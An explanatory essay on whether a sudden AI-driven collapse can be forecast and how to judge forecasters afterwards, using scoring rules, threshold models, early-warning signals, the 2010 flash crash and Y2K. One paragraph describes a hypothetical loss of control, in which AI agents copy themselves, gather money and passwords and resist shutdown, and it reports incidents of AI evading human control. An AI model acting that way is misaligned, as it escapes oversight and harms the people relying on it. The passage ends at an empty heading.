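# Predicting a sudden AI-driven collapse, and judging afterwards who foresaw it

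## What the question asks

A sudden AI-driven collapse is a rapid, large-scale failure of a financial, technical or social system, caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems or by people using them. None has happened as of 4 December 2026. Criminals have used AI tools to hack banks and government agencies this year but have not brought down a cornerstone institution, as the newsletter Big Technology acknowledged in an otherwise pessimistic article.

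The question therefore has two parts. The first is whether anyone could forecast such a collapse, beyond saying that it might happen. The second is how, if it did happen, we could tell the people who foresaw it from those who only seem to have done so. People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Officials and executives have also issued so many warnings about AI, often vaguely worded, that almost any disaster would match one of them. It therefore helps to define the terms before the outcome is known.

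### Three forms of collapse

The first example is a hypothetical financial crash. Many investment firms have handed their trading to AI agents (programs that carry out chains of actions on their own), and most of these agents run on a few similar models. A false report of a bank failure appears online. The agents all interpret it the same way and sell within seconds, and the falling prices set off further sales.

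Markets have already seen brief falls of this kind without modern AI. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes flash crashes as extreme collapses in which prices plummet and recover within minutes, and calls the route from similar AI traders to such a crash "mechanistically plausible". Agents trained on similar financial texts may take similar positions and then try to exit them at the same time. It is unsettled how far this would go. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and uses a simulation to look for the number of agents at which such correlation leads to a crash. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), however, language models traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and prices stayed closer to fair value as the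 models' share of the market grew. But random traders are an easy baseline to beat, and the result depends on the agents sharing accurate information, which they don't in the case of the false bank report.

The example is hypothetical for now because trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden (2026) describes this use in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability.

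A collapse could also start in networks or infrastructure. An attacker might use an AI system to find a flaw in software that most banks, hospitals and airlines run, and exploit it before the owners can fix it, stopping payments and flights in several countries on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an outage that gives some idea of the scale, though no AI or attacker was involved. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) cites a report by Canadian regulators that put the cost at about $5.4 billion. AI makes a deliberate outage easier to imagine. Breeden pointed out that attackers can work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it repairs, which leaves every firm that patches slowly exposed. She wanted authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they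 had.

The remaining form is a loss of human control over AI systems. A company's agents might copy themselves onto rented computers around the world, acquire money and passwords, and keep working after the company, and then governments, had tried to shut them down. Much smaller failures of control already occur. *Centralbankschefen varnar* (2026), from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reported, citing The Guardian, that a monitoring project had logged more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 in which AI systems got around human control. The project relies on public posts on X, so its total depends on what users notice and post, and doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

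One of these forms can lead to another. Agents that nobody can stop might take down a payment network, and the outage might start a panic in the markets. A forecaster who predicted only the panic would have foreseen part of the event.

### A fall in AI share prices is a different event

Investors can lose huge sums on AI without any AI system doing anything unusual. If they decide that AI companies will never earn enough to justify their share prices, the shares fall, and because those companies have borrowed heavily, their lenders may lose money too. Something like a mild version of this happened in November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week and then recovered part of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Major share indices had fallen by around 4 to 6 per cent over three months, with little effect on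 other markets, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp correction could take as much as 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Even a fall that severe would not count as a sudden AI-driven collapse, because its cause would be investors' expectations of AI companies, not anything the AI systems did.

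The distinction matters because reports of a warning can merge separate risks. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly market correction, with stretched asset prices among its causes. He also warned that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks. These risks have different mechanisms, and Dagens PS reported them separately. The trade journal Central Banking merged them in its headline, *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. *The artificial intelligence crash* (2026), a Cyprus Mail column, distinguishes a machine takeover from a burst bubble in its text but uses "crash" for both in its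 title. Anybody who remembers only the Central Banking headline could credit Bailey with foresight after a share slump, a cyberattack or a sell-off among trading agents.

Some cases will be hard to classify. Shares might start to slide on poor earnings, and AI traders might then turn the slide into a crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives some reason to expect such mixed cases, since it finds that the financing of AI and the reliance on common technology providers are both making the financial system more interconnected. A workable test of the cause is to ask whether the damage would have been nearly as large if AI systems had played no active part. If it would, the event was a fall in share prices rather than an AI-driven collapse. People would still disagree about the answer.

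### Four levels of prediction

Someone who predicts a collapse can make up to four claims about it: that it is possible, how it would happen, how likely it is, and when it will come. The first is by far the easiest to get right, and a forecaster can be right about it but wrong about the rest.

Robert Metcalfe, who developed the Ethernet networking technology, did something close to this. In December 1995 he wrote in the magazine InfoWorld that the Internet would "soon go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to an archive of predictions at Elon University. He gave eleven reasons. One was limited capacity. He argued that the network was already overloaded at times, that its basic protocols worked badly under overload, and that flat-rate pricing could not pay for expansion. The Internet did not collapse in 1996. In April 1997 he ate the column out of a bowl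 in front of about 1,000 people at a conference, as he told a mailing list of network operators in *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997).

Whether Metcalfe was right even about what was possible depends on what counts as a collapse. Large computer networks can certainly fail. Bradner (1997), who disputed his forecast in the trade press, accepted in *Was Bob a year too early?* that parts of the Internet would "undoubtedly" have serious problems, and denied only that this would amount to the collapse of the whole. If a very large outage is enough, Metcalfe was right that one could happen. He gave no probability, but his flat "will" implied near certainty, which was wrong, as was the date. He seems to have tried again, since Caslon Analytics' *Internet Meltdown* also lists a collapse in 2000 among his failed forecasts. The outage of July 2024 hardly vindicates him, because it came 28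 years late and began with a bad software update, not a shortage of capacity.

A warning is a forecast only if it includes a probability and a period. Big Technology reported that for many people in cybersecurity a major AI-driven catastrophe is a matter of "when, not if". That view has no date, so no quiet year could count against it. Current statements by AI executives and researchers vary a good deal in whether they include a probability and a period, as two examples reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) show. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a period of 6 to 12 months in which AI could potentially take over the internet, but no probability. His colleague Evan Hubinger gave both, putting the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Extinction is a far narrower event than collapse, so his figure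 cannot simply be used as a forecast of collapse.

### Probabilities, and how to score them

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of a collapse in the coming year. Where might that number come from, and how could anyone check it?

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. If a country has had four banking crises in a hundred years, the base rate is 4 per cent a year, and a forecaster adjusts it up or down to suit the circumstances. A sudden AI-driven collapse has no past cases, so forecasters have to borrow a base rate from flash crashes, computer outages or financial crises, each of which gives a different number.

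Checking a forecast is harder still, because a 10 per cent forecast is consistent with either outcome. One can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, so one collapse, or one year without a collapse, reveals almost nothing about a forecaster's calibration.

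The Brier score puts a number on each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. In a hypothetical ten-year period, a collapse happens in exactly one year, and three forecasters each repeat their own probability unchanged every year.

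| Stated probability | Score in each quiet year | Score in the collapse year | Average over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The forecaster who always expects disaster scores terribly. More surprisingly, the one who dismisses the risk altogether scores almost as well as the one who has its frequency exactly right. If the event happens in a fraction $b$ of years, the forecaster who always says $b$ averages $b(1-b)$, and the one who always says zero averages $b$. The gap between them is $b^2$. For an event that comes once in a hundred years, that is 0.0001, far too small to show up in any record a person could compile. The Brier score therefore exposes constant alarm quickly but is poor at detecting complacency about rare events.

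The forecaster who said 10 per cent every year had the frequency right but no idea which year the event would happen. In the four-level scheme, that forecast counts as a success on probability but not as a prediction of timing.

### Foresight and preparedness

Foresight depends on what someone believed before the event. People can be prepared without foresight, because preparedness depends only on which measures were in place that would reduce the harm. A hospital with a generator is prepared for a power cut even if nobody there has ever estimated the chance of one.

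Financial regulators work largely in this second way. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) sets out the aim of a system ready for "the wide range of risks it could face", which does not commit the Bank to forecasting any of them. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank told Parliament it was running simulations of "herding", in which many AI agents trade in the same direction at once, and rejected a committee's charge that its approach was "wait-and-see". Breeden said that advances in AI had surprised the Bank that spring and that it should be prepared for more surprises.

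Her speech also shows that some preparations need little prediction. She asked whether important firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from empty machines, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. Measures like these require only the belief that a large outage is possible, and they would work equally well against an AI-assisted attack and a botched update. She also raised a trading halt for markets full of faulty AI agents, which requires a view of how the failure would happen. Deciding how much to spend on either kind of measure requires at least a rough probability, but hardly any of this requires predicting a date. She put most of these ideas as questions, and the measures would still have to be built before they protected anyone.

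People can also forecast a disaster without preparing for it. The newsletter Big Technology complains that the AI industry can see a disaster coming and is waiting for it before taking action. This is an opinion piece, and the industry would dispute it. The Bank of England is a less clear case. In July 2026 it warned that AI had raised the risks to financial stability. That same month, LBC reported, it proposed lowering the leverage requirement on large, mainly domestic British banks by around 0.2 percentage points. The requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its assets with capital that can absorb losses. The Bank of England considers British banks resilient and expects the change to support growth, so it would not agree that it had left them less prepared, and it may well be right. But if a crash did come, its warnings would not show whether the banks had held enough capital.

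## Why a sudden collapse is hard to forecast

No AI-driven collapse has happened before, so forecasters can draw only on years without one, and each such year is weak evidence about how likely a rare event is.

### What quiet years show

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of collapse at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 5 per cent. Suppose too that one of them is right and that the risk never changes. Twenty years then pass without a collapse. If the first forecaster is right, the chance of such a run is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 per cent. If the second is right, it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent. The ratio of the two measures how strongly the quiet years favour the lower figure:

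$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{0.95^{20}} \approx \frac{0.818}{0.358} \approx 2.3$$

| Quiet years | Chance if the risk is 1% a year | Chance if the risk is 5% a year | Evidence for the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 81% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 7.9 to 1 |

Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should still give the higher one about a 30 per cent chance after 20 years without a collapse. The record for AI is much shorter. ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass public, came out in November 2022, and the four years since then provide very little evidence for either forecaster over the other. A single collapse would favour the higher figure by 5 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from 39 years without one.

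Even this calculation gives too much weight to the years without a collapse, because it assumes the risk is constant. AI systems are far more capable and more widely used in 2026 than they were in 2022, so the absence of a collapse in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2027.

More fundamentally, nobody has a full list of the events that need probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Past data cover only the first group. The list of imagined routes to collapse is still growing. In October 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* described research on how AI speculators might coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. This mechanism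 differs from the herding that worries the Bank of England.

Carpenter and colleagues propose to lengthen the list deliberately. Their model is American terrorism insurance, where the government makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. This should help with the two easier levels of prediction, that a collapse is possible and how it would happen. It helps less with the third, because an underwriter's probability for an unprecedented event is still a judgement that can't be checked against past claims. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this ambiguity.

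### Small differences and large outcomes

Studying the people, or the programs, whose actions would add up to a collapse may not make up for the missing history. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this approach can fail even for a forecaster who knows almost everything about them.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins in. In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. An observer comparing the two crowds beforehand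 would have found them practically identical. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

The general rule is short. If $F(x)$ is the share of the crowd whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ is the share rioting at time $t$, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. The jump doesn't depend on the artificial neatness of the first example. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Working through his equation with a standard deviation of 12, the riot stalls at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, practically everyone joins. The average person is equally reluctant in both crowds, but the second contains slightly more people at the very low end, and they are enough to carry it past the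 point where the first one stalls. A forecaster would have to measure the spread of thresholds very precisely to tell which crowd was which.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person act by mistake now and then, with a probability that falls as the size of the crowd gets further from that person's threshold. At one of their settings, the average error rate was about 3 per cent. This added randomness removed most of the unpredictability. When a riot reaches a size at which no one else's threshold is met, somebody eventually joins by mistake and it keeps growing, so a single missing person no longer decides the outcome. Errors can also start a riot in a crowd where no one would otherwise have gone first. These effects were stronger in larger groups.

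Their result weakens Granovetter's example as an argument that collapses are unpredictable in principle. Forecasting a collapse is still hard, because the forecaster needs to know roughly how the thresholds are distributed and because, as Macy and Evtushenko point out, Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real behaviour.

AI trading agents are worrying if their thresholds are bunched together. If 100 agents would each sell as soon as one other agent did, the market could stay calm for years until a single stray sale set off all of them. Breeden described the same danger without the mathematics at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, warning that agents built alike could "amplify volatility in stress". *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026), which reported her remarks, contrasted such agents with human herds,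 whose members hesitate and panic at different speeds. Regulators could in principle measure how alike the agents are by testing them on the same false news. The results would be better evidence of the danger than a quiet market, but only for the news regulators had thought to test.

### Why the revolutions of 1989 surprised people

The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain sudden political collapses, and to explain why nobody can see the thresholds beforehand. Open dissent is dangerous, so people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public position against the discomfort of misrepresenting a private one. As the opposition appears to grow, joining it becomes safer, and people switch sides in order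 of how strongly they favour change. A hated government can therefore have solid public support until a minor event starts people switching, and then lose it within weeks.

Even people with every reason to be well informed were surprised. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, publicly predicted the monarchy's fall but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin said in Switzerland that his own generation would be dead before the revolution came to Russia.

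Kuran wrote that article before communist rule collapsed across Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989. In *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991), he applied the theory to those revolutions, arguing that East Europeans had hidden their hostility so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. A few months after the Berlin Wall opened, he had East Germans surveyed on whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

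Such revolutions soon came to look inevitable. Once a government falls, people can voice grievances they had hidden. Many people also exaggerate how early they turned against the old order, because it is now prudent to have done so. Historians then select the evidence that makes the revolution look inevitable. Kuran's example is the Russian strikes before 1917, which some writers treat as a sign of growing revolutionary feeling, although there were far fewer in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that. Similarly, Turkey, Brazil and India suffered severe economic shocks in the 1970s without a revolution, which makes it harder to blame Iran's revolution on economic disappointment.

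Kuran's theory explains the surprise well, but it is hard to test because it depends on private opinions that forecasters cannot observe. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested a version of it in computer simulations, which can show that the mechanism is coherent but not that it operated in Leipzig or Tehran. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concluded from surveys conducted in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime, whereas Kuran emphasises how invincible the regime looked. Both could be true, since people who overrate their chances are probably the first to march.

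A sudden AI-driven collapse is hard to forecast partly because companies keep relevant information private. A bank, for example, has commercial reasons not to reveal how closely its trading agents resemble a rival's, or how often they have nearly failed. If a crash exposed those facts, they would seem obvious in hindsight, even though outsiders could not have known them beforehand.

### Looking for warning signs

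Some scientists hope to make up for the lack of past cases by watching how a system behaves shortly before it fails. Lakes, climates and financial markets can have tipping points, at which a small further change abruptly shifts the whole system into a different state. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) wrote that tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, but argued that many different systems may give similar signals as they approach one.

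The main signal is a slower recovery from small disturbances. A simple model shows why this would be visible in data. Let $x_t$ be a system's distance from its normal state at time $t$, let $a$ (between 0 and 1) be the fraction of that distance left over at the next step, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{variance of } x = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

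When $a$ is 0.5, disturbances fade fast and the system's variance is about 1.3 times that of the shocks. When $a$ is 0.9, the system's variance is about 5.3 times that of the shocks. Near a tipping point $a$ approaches 1, so the system swings more widely and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. An analyst can look for both changes without understanding their cause.

At least one large field experiment found such signals. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes how researchers added predatory fish to a lake over three years to overturn its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers caused the change themselves, did it slowly, and had a second lake to show what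 normal variation looked like. Anyone trying to forecast a collapse of the world's financial system has no second system to compare it with.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, objected to the common practice of testing the signals on data that preceded known collapses. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and kept only the runs that collapsed by chance. Those runs also tended to show the supposed warning signs. A stable system can collapse by chance only by moving far from its normal state, and such a long excursion produces rising variance and successive values that resemble each other. A prosecutor commits the fallacy in the title by arguing that because an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, someone who matches it is rarely innocent.

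A hypothetical calculation shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that a signal precedes nine out of ten collapses, that it also appears in one out of ten quiet years, and that collapses come once a century. In 1,000 years there would be ten collapses, nine of them with a signal, and 99 quiet years with the same signal. Only 9 of the 108 signals, about 8 per cent, would be followed by a collapse. Someone who studied only the ten collapses would think the signal excellent. (Judging forecasters only after a disaster leads to the same mistake about people.)

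A signal that raises the probability from 1 to 8 per cent would be well worth having, and Boettiger and Hastings did not show that the signals never work. But the method is poorly suited to an AI collapse. Scheffer and colleagues, quoted by Kloor in *Just Before Collapse* (2009), thought that researchers could locate thresholds in systems where they can observe transitions repeatedly, such as lakes and ranges. Some transitions may also give no notice. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) cites a paper by Hastings and Wysham, who state in its title that ecological regime shifts "can occur with no warning". A cyberattack on shared software would probably give none either, because the software works normally until somebody exploits the flaw.

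### Sornette's case that some crashes are predictable

The physicist Didier Sornette is more optimistic. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he argued that some extreme events differ in kind from the smaller ones around them. Ordinary market falls come in a wide range of sizes, and nothing marks out in advance the one that will grow large. A few giants, which he called dragon-kings, result instead from feedback that builds up over months or years, as when investors buy because others are buying. Such a build-up should leave a pattern in the price. His model describes it as

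$$\ln p(t) = A + B(t_c - t)^m + C(t_c - t)^m \cos(\omega \ln(t_c - t) - \phi)$$

where $p$ is the price and $t_c$ is the time at which the bubble is most likely to end. The term with $B$ makes the price grow at an ever faster rate, and the cosine adds swings that come closer and closer together as $t_c$ approaches. Fitting the curve to past prices gives an estimate of $t_c$, and hence a forecast of timing, the hardest of the four levels.

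Unlike most people who claim to foresee crashes, Sornette has published dated forecasts. In July 2009 he and his colleagues wrote that the Chinese stock market was in a bubble that would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than 20 per cent by the end of the month, so the forecast was about a week early but otherwise right. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou had made a much less accurate forecast, that American shares would recover until about the beginning of 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 rose by about 26 per cent in 2003.

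A method with one impressive hit and one bad miss might have real skill or none. The equation has seven adjustable quantities, so it is easy to fit to past prices and a good fit proves little. To test the method more strictly, Sornette's group sealed forecasts for four assets in November 2009 and published digital fingerprints of the documents, so that nobody could alter them undetected before their release six months later. This is an excellent way to keep a forecaster honest, but four forecasts are far too few to establish calibration.

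His argument rules out the claim that all crashes are equally unforeseeable. It is unclear how far it extends to AI, because it requires a long build-up that outsiders can measure. The share prices of AI companies might show one, but a fall in those prices is a different event from an AI-driven collapse. If thousands of similar trading agents were set to react to the same false report, there would be no such build-up to measure beforehand.

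### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The closest precedent is the crash of 6 May 2010, in which conventional automated trading, without modern AI, played a large part. American share indices, already down that day, fell by about a further 5 or 6 per cent within minutes in the afternoon, then recovered most of that sudden loss within about half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

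Worries about European government debt had already made the market volatile, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 pm a large investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, known as E-Minis and worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing holdings. Its program was set to sell at a target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program, which was tied to volume, sold faster.

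At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The disorder in individual shares lasted longer, because many firms had withdrawn after their own systems paused. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

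People still disagreed about the causes afterwards. The exchange objected that the firm's sales were a small share of the day's volume and that the firm had made more than half of them while prices were rising again. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The official report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

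It was clear enough beforehand that such a crash was possible. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day, and many people partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold automatically as prices fell. The mathematician Paul Wilmott drew the comparison in a July 2009 New York Times article, *Hurrying Into the Next Panic?*, and warned that high-frequency trading could destabilise markets through similar feedback. Ten months before the crash, he was right that it was possible and partly right about the general mechanism. No one could reasonably have been expected to foresee the details, such as a selling program that sped up in response to trading among the computers buying from it.

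Estimating a probability was harder. One earlier crash in about 23 years suggests a base rate of roughly 4 per cent a year, but a single case is a very weak basis for a rate, and markets had changed enormously since 1987. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara claimed in 2011 that a measure of one-sided trading had risen well before the 2010 crash. But Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko found in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that the measure peaked only after the crash and predicted volatility poorly. Traders that afternoon could see that the market was fragile, which might have justified a higher probability for the day, but there is no good evidence that anyone could have predicted the hour.

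The exchange had installed the five-second halt to interrupt runaway price moves, whatever their cause, and it worked even though nobody had forecast the event.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast can also change the outcome, because people react to it. Kuran observed that announcing a high risk of revolution might start one, or might prompt the government to prevent it. Similarly, a public forecast that a bank will fail can make depositors withdraw their money and bring the bank down. A warning about AI could have a better result if it led people to fix the problem, though they might later conclude that the warning was false.

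The best-known example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many systems would treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. By common estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars finding and fixing the faults. Some forecasts were alarming and precise. Edward Yardeni, chief economist of Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance that Y2K would cause a severe global recession in 2000 at 70 per cent.

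Very little happened. Payments and electricity supplies continued almost everywhere, and there was no recession that year. There were some failures, including one at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Yardeni's forecast earns a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50 per cent. Whether he deserves that score depends on whether the repairs prevented the disaster.

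The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most preparations for the Y2K bug had been unnecessary. Countries that spent little, such as Italy and Russia, came through about as well as those that spent heavily, and so did the many small businesses that had prepared little. He thought most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. But Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led Y2K work at the consulting firm Deloitte, argued in *The millennium bug was real* (2019) that engineers had found and corrected serious faults, and that the quiet New Year was the result of their work.

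Quiggin's comparison is the best evidence available, because it comes close to showing what happens without repairs. It is strong evidence against the predictions of general collapse and suggests that much of the money was wasted. But some of the countries that did little depended less on computers, and all of them could use software and equipment that manufacturers had already corrected for customers elsewhere. Their experience shows that a country could safely do little while others did a lot, but nobody knows what would have happened if every country had done little. The engineers who repaired systems at banks and power companies may well have prevented serious failures.

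Breeden's warning about trading agents could lead to the same argument. If exchanges install better trading halts and no crash follows, critics will say she exaggerated, and her supporters will credit the halts. A forecaster can limit the confusion by giving two probabilities in advance, say 5 per cent a year if exchanges do nothing and 1 per cent if they act. Later judges would know which figure to score, but the other would remain untested. By the quiet-years calculation, they might also need half a century to tell a 5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent one.

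## Why a disaster makes bad forecasters look good

Almost nobody scores forecasters' predictions over half a century. People usually ask who forecast well only after a disaster, and then they check only what each forecaster had said about it. Someone who predicts disaster every year will always pass that test. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem this creates for honest forecasters, who will look worse after a disaster than colleagues who exaggerated the risk.

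### The extremist who wins on the worst days

They demonstrated it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, which could stand for anything with occasional extremes, such as yearly losses in a financial market. Each outcome $Y$ is the sum of a part $\mu$ that a well-informed forecaster can know beforehand and a part $\varepsilon$ that is pure noise:

$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

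Both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, and the fractions are their variances, so two thirds of the variation is unpredictable. The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$ and forecasts exactly that. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average, which is zero, and always forecasts zero. The "extremist" also knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5 to it, which is far too much. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error, where lower is better.

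| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's over all outcomes, but the extremist does best on the highest 5 per cent, which are the ones that make the news.

The reason is that an extremely high outcome usually owes most of its size to noise, which even the perfect forecaster could not have known about. If the outcome turns out to be $y$, the perfect forecaster will on average have said only $y/3$, and the extremist $y/3 + 2.5$. Their expected squared errors are

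$$\text{perfect: } \left(\tfrac{2}{3}y\right)^2 + \tfrac{2}{9}, \qquad \text{extremist: } \left(\tfrac{2}{3}y - \tfrac{5}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{2}{9}$$

The extremist's average error is smaller whenever $y$ is above 1.875, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. More generally, a forecaster who always adds $b$ beats the perfect forecaster on average when $y > b/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the noise variance were 0.1 instead of two thirds, the outcome would have to exceed 12.5 for the extremist to win, which practically never happens. The dilemma therefore arises only where events are hard to predict, as Lerch and colleagues also found when they varied the noise. It can arise with collapses because they are hard to predict.

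The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast American growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. A model whose parameters could drift over time was the most accurate overall. When they scored only the quarters with very weak growth, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with fixed parameters scored better. Stranger still, in the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

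### One collapse in 50 years

The dilemma is just as strong when forecasters give probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a collapse happens once in 50 years. One forecaster gives it a 2 per cent chance every year, which matches the true frequency, and another gives it a 50 per cent chance every year.

| Stated probability | Brier score in the collapse year | Brier score in each quiet year | Average over 50 years |
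|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Over the whole period, the forecaster who said 50 per cent has a score about 13 times worse than the other forecaster's. But on the day after the collapse, the first seems to have seen it coming and the other seems to have dismissed it. If judges look only at the collapse year, a forecast of $p$ scores $(p-1)^2$, so the best possible forecast is 100 per cent, however small the risk really was.

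Forecasters can anticipate this. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, pointed out that a doomsayer faces no consequences while the economy does well, because nobody checks the forecast, but can expect television interviews and book sales if a crisis comes. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, competing forecasters also tend to state more extreme probabilities than accuracy would justify. Lerch and colleagues also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the experts who got the most media attention tended to be less accurate. So the best-known predictions before a collapse are likely to include many exaggerated ones.

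### Lucky guesses

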